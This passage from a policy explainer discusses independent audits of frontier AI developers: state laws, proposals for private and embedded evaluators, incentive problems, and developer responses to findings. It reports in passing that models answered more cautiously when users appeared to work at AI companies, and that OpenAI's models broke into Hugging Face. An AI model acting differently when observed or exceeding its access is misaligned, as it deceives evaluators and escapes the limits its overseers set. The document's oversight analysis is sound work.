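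- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Placing evaluators inside the company protects the weights better than sending them to a government building. Evaluators could watch the model's development and might notice if the company prepared a special version for a test. But they would probably use the company's computers, where the developer could read their questions. To keep a test secret, they would need something like the EU's power to switch off logging, or an enclave that the developer doesn't control. They would also need safeguards against becoming too friendly with the people they inspect, such as moving to a different company every year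 or two.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In November 2026, METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for 18 months, the length would double five times, to 32 times what it was when the law passed. The regulator would need to write most of its test questions late in that period, or they would be too easy by the time it could use them.

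None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to comply with any state rules on independent audits.

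## Independent auditors between the regulator and the developer

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and Virginia have passed laws that prepare for such auditors. In the full version of this design, the government sets or approves a standard and licenses private auditors to apply it. State legislators call these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). An auditor sees the developer's secrets and decides whether the developer meets the standard. The regulator and the public learn the conclusion but don't see most of the evidence.

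| | The regulator runs the test | A licensed auditor runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The regulator | The regulator, or a body whose standards it approves |
| Who holds the questions | The regulator | The auditor, unless the regulator supplies them |
| Who sees the developer's secrets | The regulator's staff | The auditor's staff |
| What the regulator learns | Whatever its access allows | The conclusion, and as much of the evidence as the law provides |
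| Who chooses the tester | The government | Usually the developer |

The auditor usually keeps its own test questions secret and sees the developer's secrets, so the design moves the mutual privacy problem without solving it. Someone still has to run the questions on the model, and the developer can read any that pass through its API. But a developer may be more willing to trust a private firm, which it can sue, than a government, which might prosecute it. The regulator has to trust a conclusion that it can't fully check. The regulator could keep more control by writing the questions itself and lending them to the auditor. It would then need no access to the weights, but the auditor's staff could leak the questions.

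### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed licensed private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and each AI company would buy regulatory services from a private regulator. The regulator could be a business or a nonprofit, and would need a licence wherever it operates. It would choose its own methods, from risk assessment software to complaints procedures. The government would license several private regulators in each field so that they compete, and check that they achieve the outcomes.

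Companies would like to buy the most lenient regulation on offer, so Clark and Hadfield don't want private regulators to compete on how well they achieve the public goals. The government would set the level they must all achieve, and they would compete on other things, such as cost.

This works only if the government can measure the outcomes, which is hard for rare disasters. Suppose the companies under a good private regulator cause a serious accident once every 50 years on average, and those under a bad one cause one every ten years. The chance of a decade without an accident is 82% under the good regulator and 37% under the bad one, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a regulator is good. The government needs a quicker check. It could keep its own secret test and run it on some of the models that the private regulators have approved.

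The later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) accepts that the approach won't work in all circumstances. It adds that private regulators could adapt their services to countries that want different outcomes. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry, but in 2024 he backed the idea and called for a market in AI testing companies.

### AVERI's assurance levels

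*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan for private AI audits. AVERI published it in January 2026 with contributors from more than 20 other organisations, before its double-blind trial with Google DeepMind. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, and a model's answers don't show how well the company guards its weights. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

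The plan grades each audit by how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
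| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and an examination of all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The levels on AVERI's scale are different from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which describe what an evaluator can see and change. An auditor with deep access could still provide little assurance, for example if the company had prepared a special model for the audit. Licensing an auditor therefore doesn't replace the technical checks for model substitution. AVERI's scale also implies that no audit in 2026 can rule out determined deception by the developer.

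AVERI suggests protecting the developer's secrets by showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarize it. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, so the developer shouldn't control the system that writes it. The plan also lets auditors choose their own measures and calls for safeguards against companies gaming the criteria. The company can correct factual errors in the report but shouldn't influence its conclusions. The public may get a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text.

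Each report would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. If the developer changed the model in a way that mattered, the conclusions would lapse automatically.

AVERI wants standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose each auditor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. If a developer can privately try five auditors and publish only the best report, its chance of approval rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring the developer to register each audit before it starts would make the bad results visible.

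The auditors also need oversight. AVERI proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in a bigger role for outside evaluators.

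### What three states have enacted

The Illinois governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

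Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every year from 2028, an auditor checks whether the company has complied with the relevant section of the Act, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard it is audited against, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The Act doesn't require the auditor to ask the model any questions. An auditor that only reads documents has no test questions to protect, so the Act deals almost entirely with the developer's secrets.

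The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. If an auditor wanted to run its own test to check a claim, the developer could argue that the auditor is entitled only to documents. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and forbid it from copying or removing material or taking notes. These limits make theft harder, but they also make it harder for the auditor to do its own calculations or to show later what it saw.

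The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret.

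The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the report, but they too can get it only "with redactions". If the attorney general suspects that the developer has used a trade-secret claim to hide an embarrassing finding, the Act provides no direct way to read the finding. Yet the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests. The legislature could therefore require developers to give the state unredacted reports without exposing their secrets to rivals.

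Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies the Act covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. That share is far smaller for the leading developers, so bad publicity will probably deter them more than the penalty.

California and Virginia have focused first on the auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws. It was published by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts advised legislators in Illinois and testified in California. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission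 to study how the state should license IVOs. A licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the test | The developer writes the framework and hires the auditor, who chooses the methods | Working groups will write the standards for auditors | Nobody yet |
| Access for the auditor | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | None that Transparency Coalition mentions | None yet |
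| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | No rule that Transparency Coalition mentions | No rule yet |

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but has no register or licence for auditors. They need "demonstrated competence", but no official confirms it in advance. California will have a register and standards, but its transparency law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. A state that combined Illinois's requirement with California's register and standards would come much closer to the design that Clark and Hadfield proposed.

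### Who controls what auditors publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals.

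Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. According to Stan, Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

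The replies partly confirm the story. Anthropic's approval right applies to new evaluators, who have the least experience resisting pressure from a developer. OpenAI's approach is better for readers because it lets an evaluator announce a large cut, which at least warns them that something is missing. But developers and evaluators may disagree about what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

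Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* recounts that researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, for their report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. They said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified. Readers can't spot a softened sentence the way they can spot a blacked-out one. Evaluators could solve this by giving the regulator their draft from before the company commented.

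Amodei had reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objects that any company starting with such a reservation has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because some findings, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard, would be dangerous to publish. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, makes the stronger objection that companies will decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons. Her objection supports letting someone other than the developer settle disputes about redactions.

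### Working inside the company

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

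Embedded evaluators can talk to the people who make a model. Chiodo considers this more important than reading documents, because an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none.

But independent auditors would struggle to keep a test secret from the developer, as would the government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies. METR's team uses equipment that Anthropic supplies, and Reuters reports that negotiators also discussed having the developers' employees watch embedded evaluators at work. Evaluators could have colleagues outside the company run secret tests.

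Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for evaluators to learn good practice from other companies.

The model may also behave differently for them. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, in which researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator with an employee's account should therefore repeat important tests from an ordinary customer's account.

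Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for Friday drinks will become friends with them and find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the auditors would help, but the developer would then have to reveal its secrets to more people.

### Payment and the shortage of auditors

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

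A simple calculation shows why payment by the developer is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting. Suppose an auditor has n clients that pay equal fees. If it writes an unfavourable report, that client leaves with probability q, so the auditor loses on average a share q/n of its income. If it writes a dishonestly favourable report, it loses its licence, and all its income, with probability d. On purely financial grounds, honesty pays if:

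d > q / n

With q at 50%, the licensing body needs to catch only one dishonest report in 200 if the auditor has 100 clients, but one in eight if it has four. There are few frontier developers, so a firm that audits only them is closer to the four-client case. Accenture has plenty of other income, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

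An auditor that has more to lose from a scandal than from losing a client won't necessarily be honest. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, to show what an accounting firm risks. But Andersen had many clients, and the risk of ruin didn't prevent the failure. The partners responsible for a client's account can depend on that client even if the firm doesn't.

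Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to give a favorable result. The state could remove this pressure by choosing the auditors and paying them from a charge on developers. It already has a way to collect the charge, because the Act makes large developers pay the cost of administering the Act.

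*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, but personal ties are harder to avoid. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work for METR.

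Such ties are common because the field has few qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. AVERI's plan includes waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the supply of auditors just as Illinois begins to require them.

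Government testers don't depend on fees, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a supposedly independent division, were informally answering to a White House office.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit protects the public only if somebody acts on it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers then looked for public evidence of a response:

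- They classified 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by developers' own published standards.
- Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. In 154 of the 179 cases (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.
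- Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure measures public accountability better than it measures safety. The researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would appear to have ignored it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have addressed 57% of the significant risks instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of some repairs, but they can usually confirm that they made them.

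In most of these evaluations, the company also had no legal duty to respond. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the fault and checking the repair. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to recommend improvements where it finds material deviations, but it doesn't require the developer to answer the recommendations. Next year's auditor may notice that nothing has changed, if the developer gives it last year's report. A better rule would give the company a deadline to fix each serious fault or explain publicly why it won't. The auditor could then repeat the relevant part of the test with new questions.

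### Whether a limited audit is better than none

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the approach Illinois built its law on. It examines SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, which lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. It argues that detailed rules could quickly become outdated, while waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed to serious risks. A law that produces evidence now would help legislators write better rules later. The report accepts that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which illustrates how small the field is.

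By this reasoning, an Illinois audit is better than relying on the company's word, even if the auditor never tests a model. The auditor is an outsider who reads the unredacted documents and can discover that the company has ignored its own framework.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* is more cautious. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

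The Illinois Act also has a narrow scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged 60 users to harm themselves in separate conversations would fall outside this definition. A company could therefore pass its audit and advertise the result to customers who reasonably assume that the audit covers such harm. AVERI's plan would include self-harm, and customers could at least see from its assurance levels how thorough the audit was.

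Illinois could reduce the danger of false reassurance by requiring each published summary to state which risks the auditor examined and whether it tested the model itself. The state's emergency management agency must report on the Act by January 2029 and can recommend changes based on the first audits.
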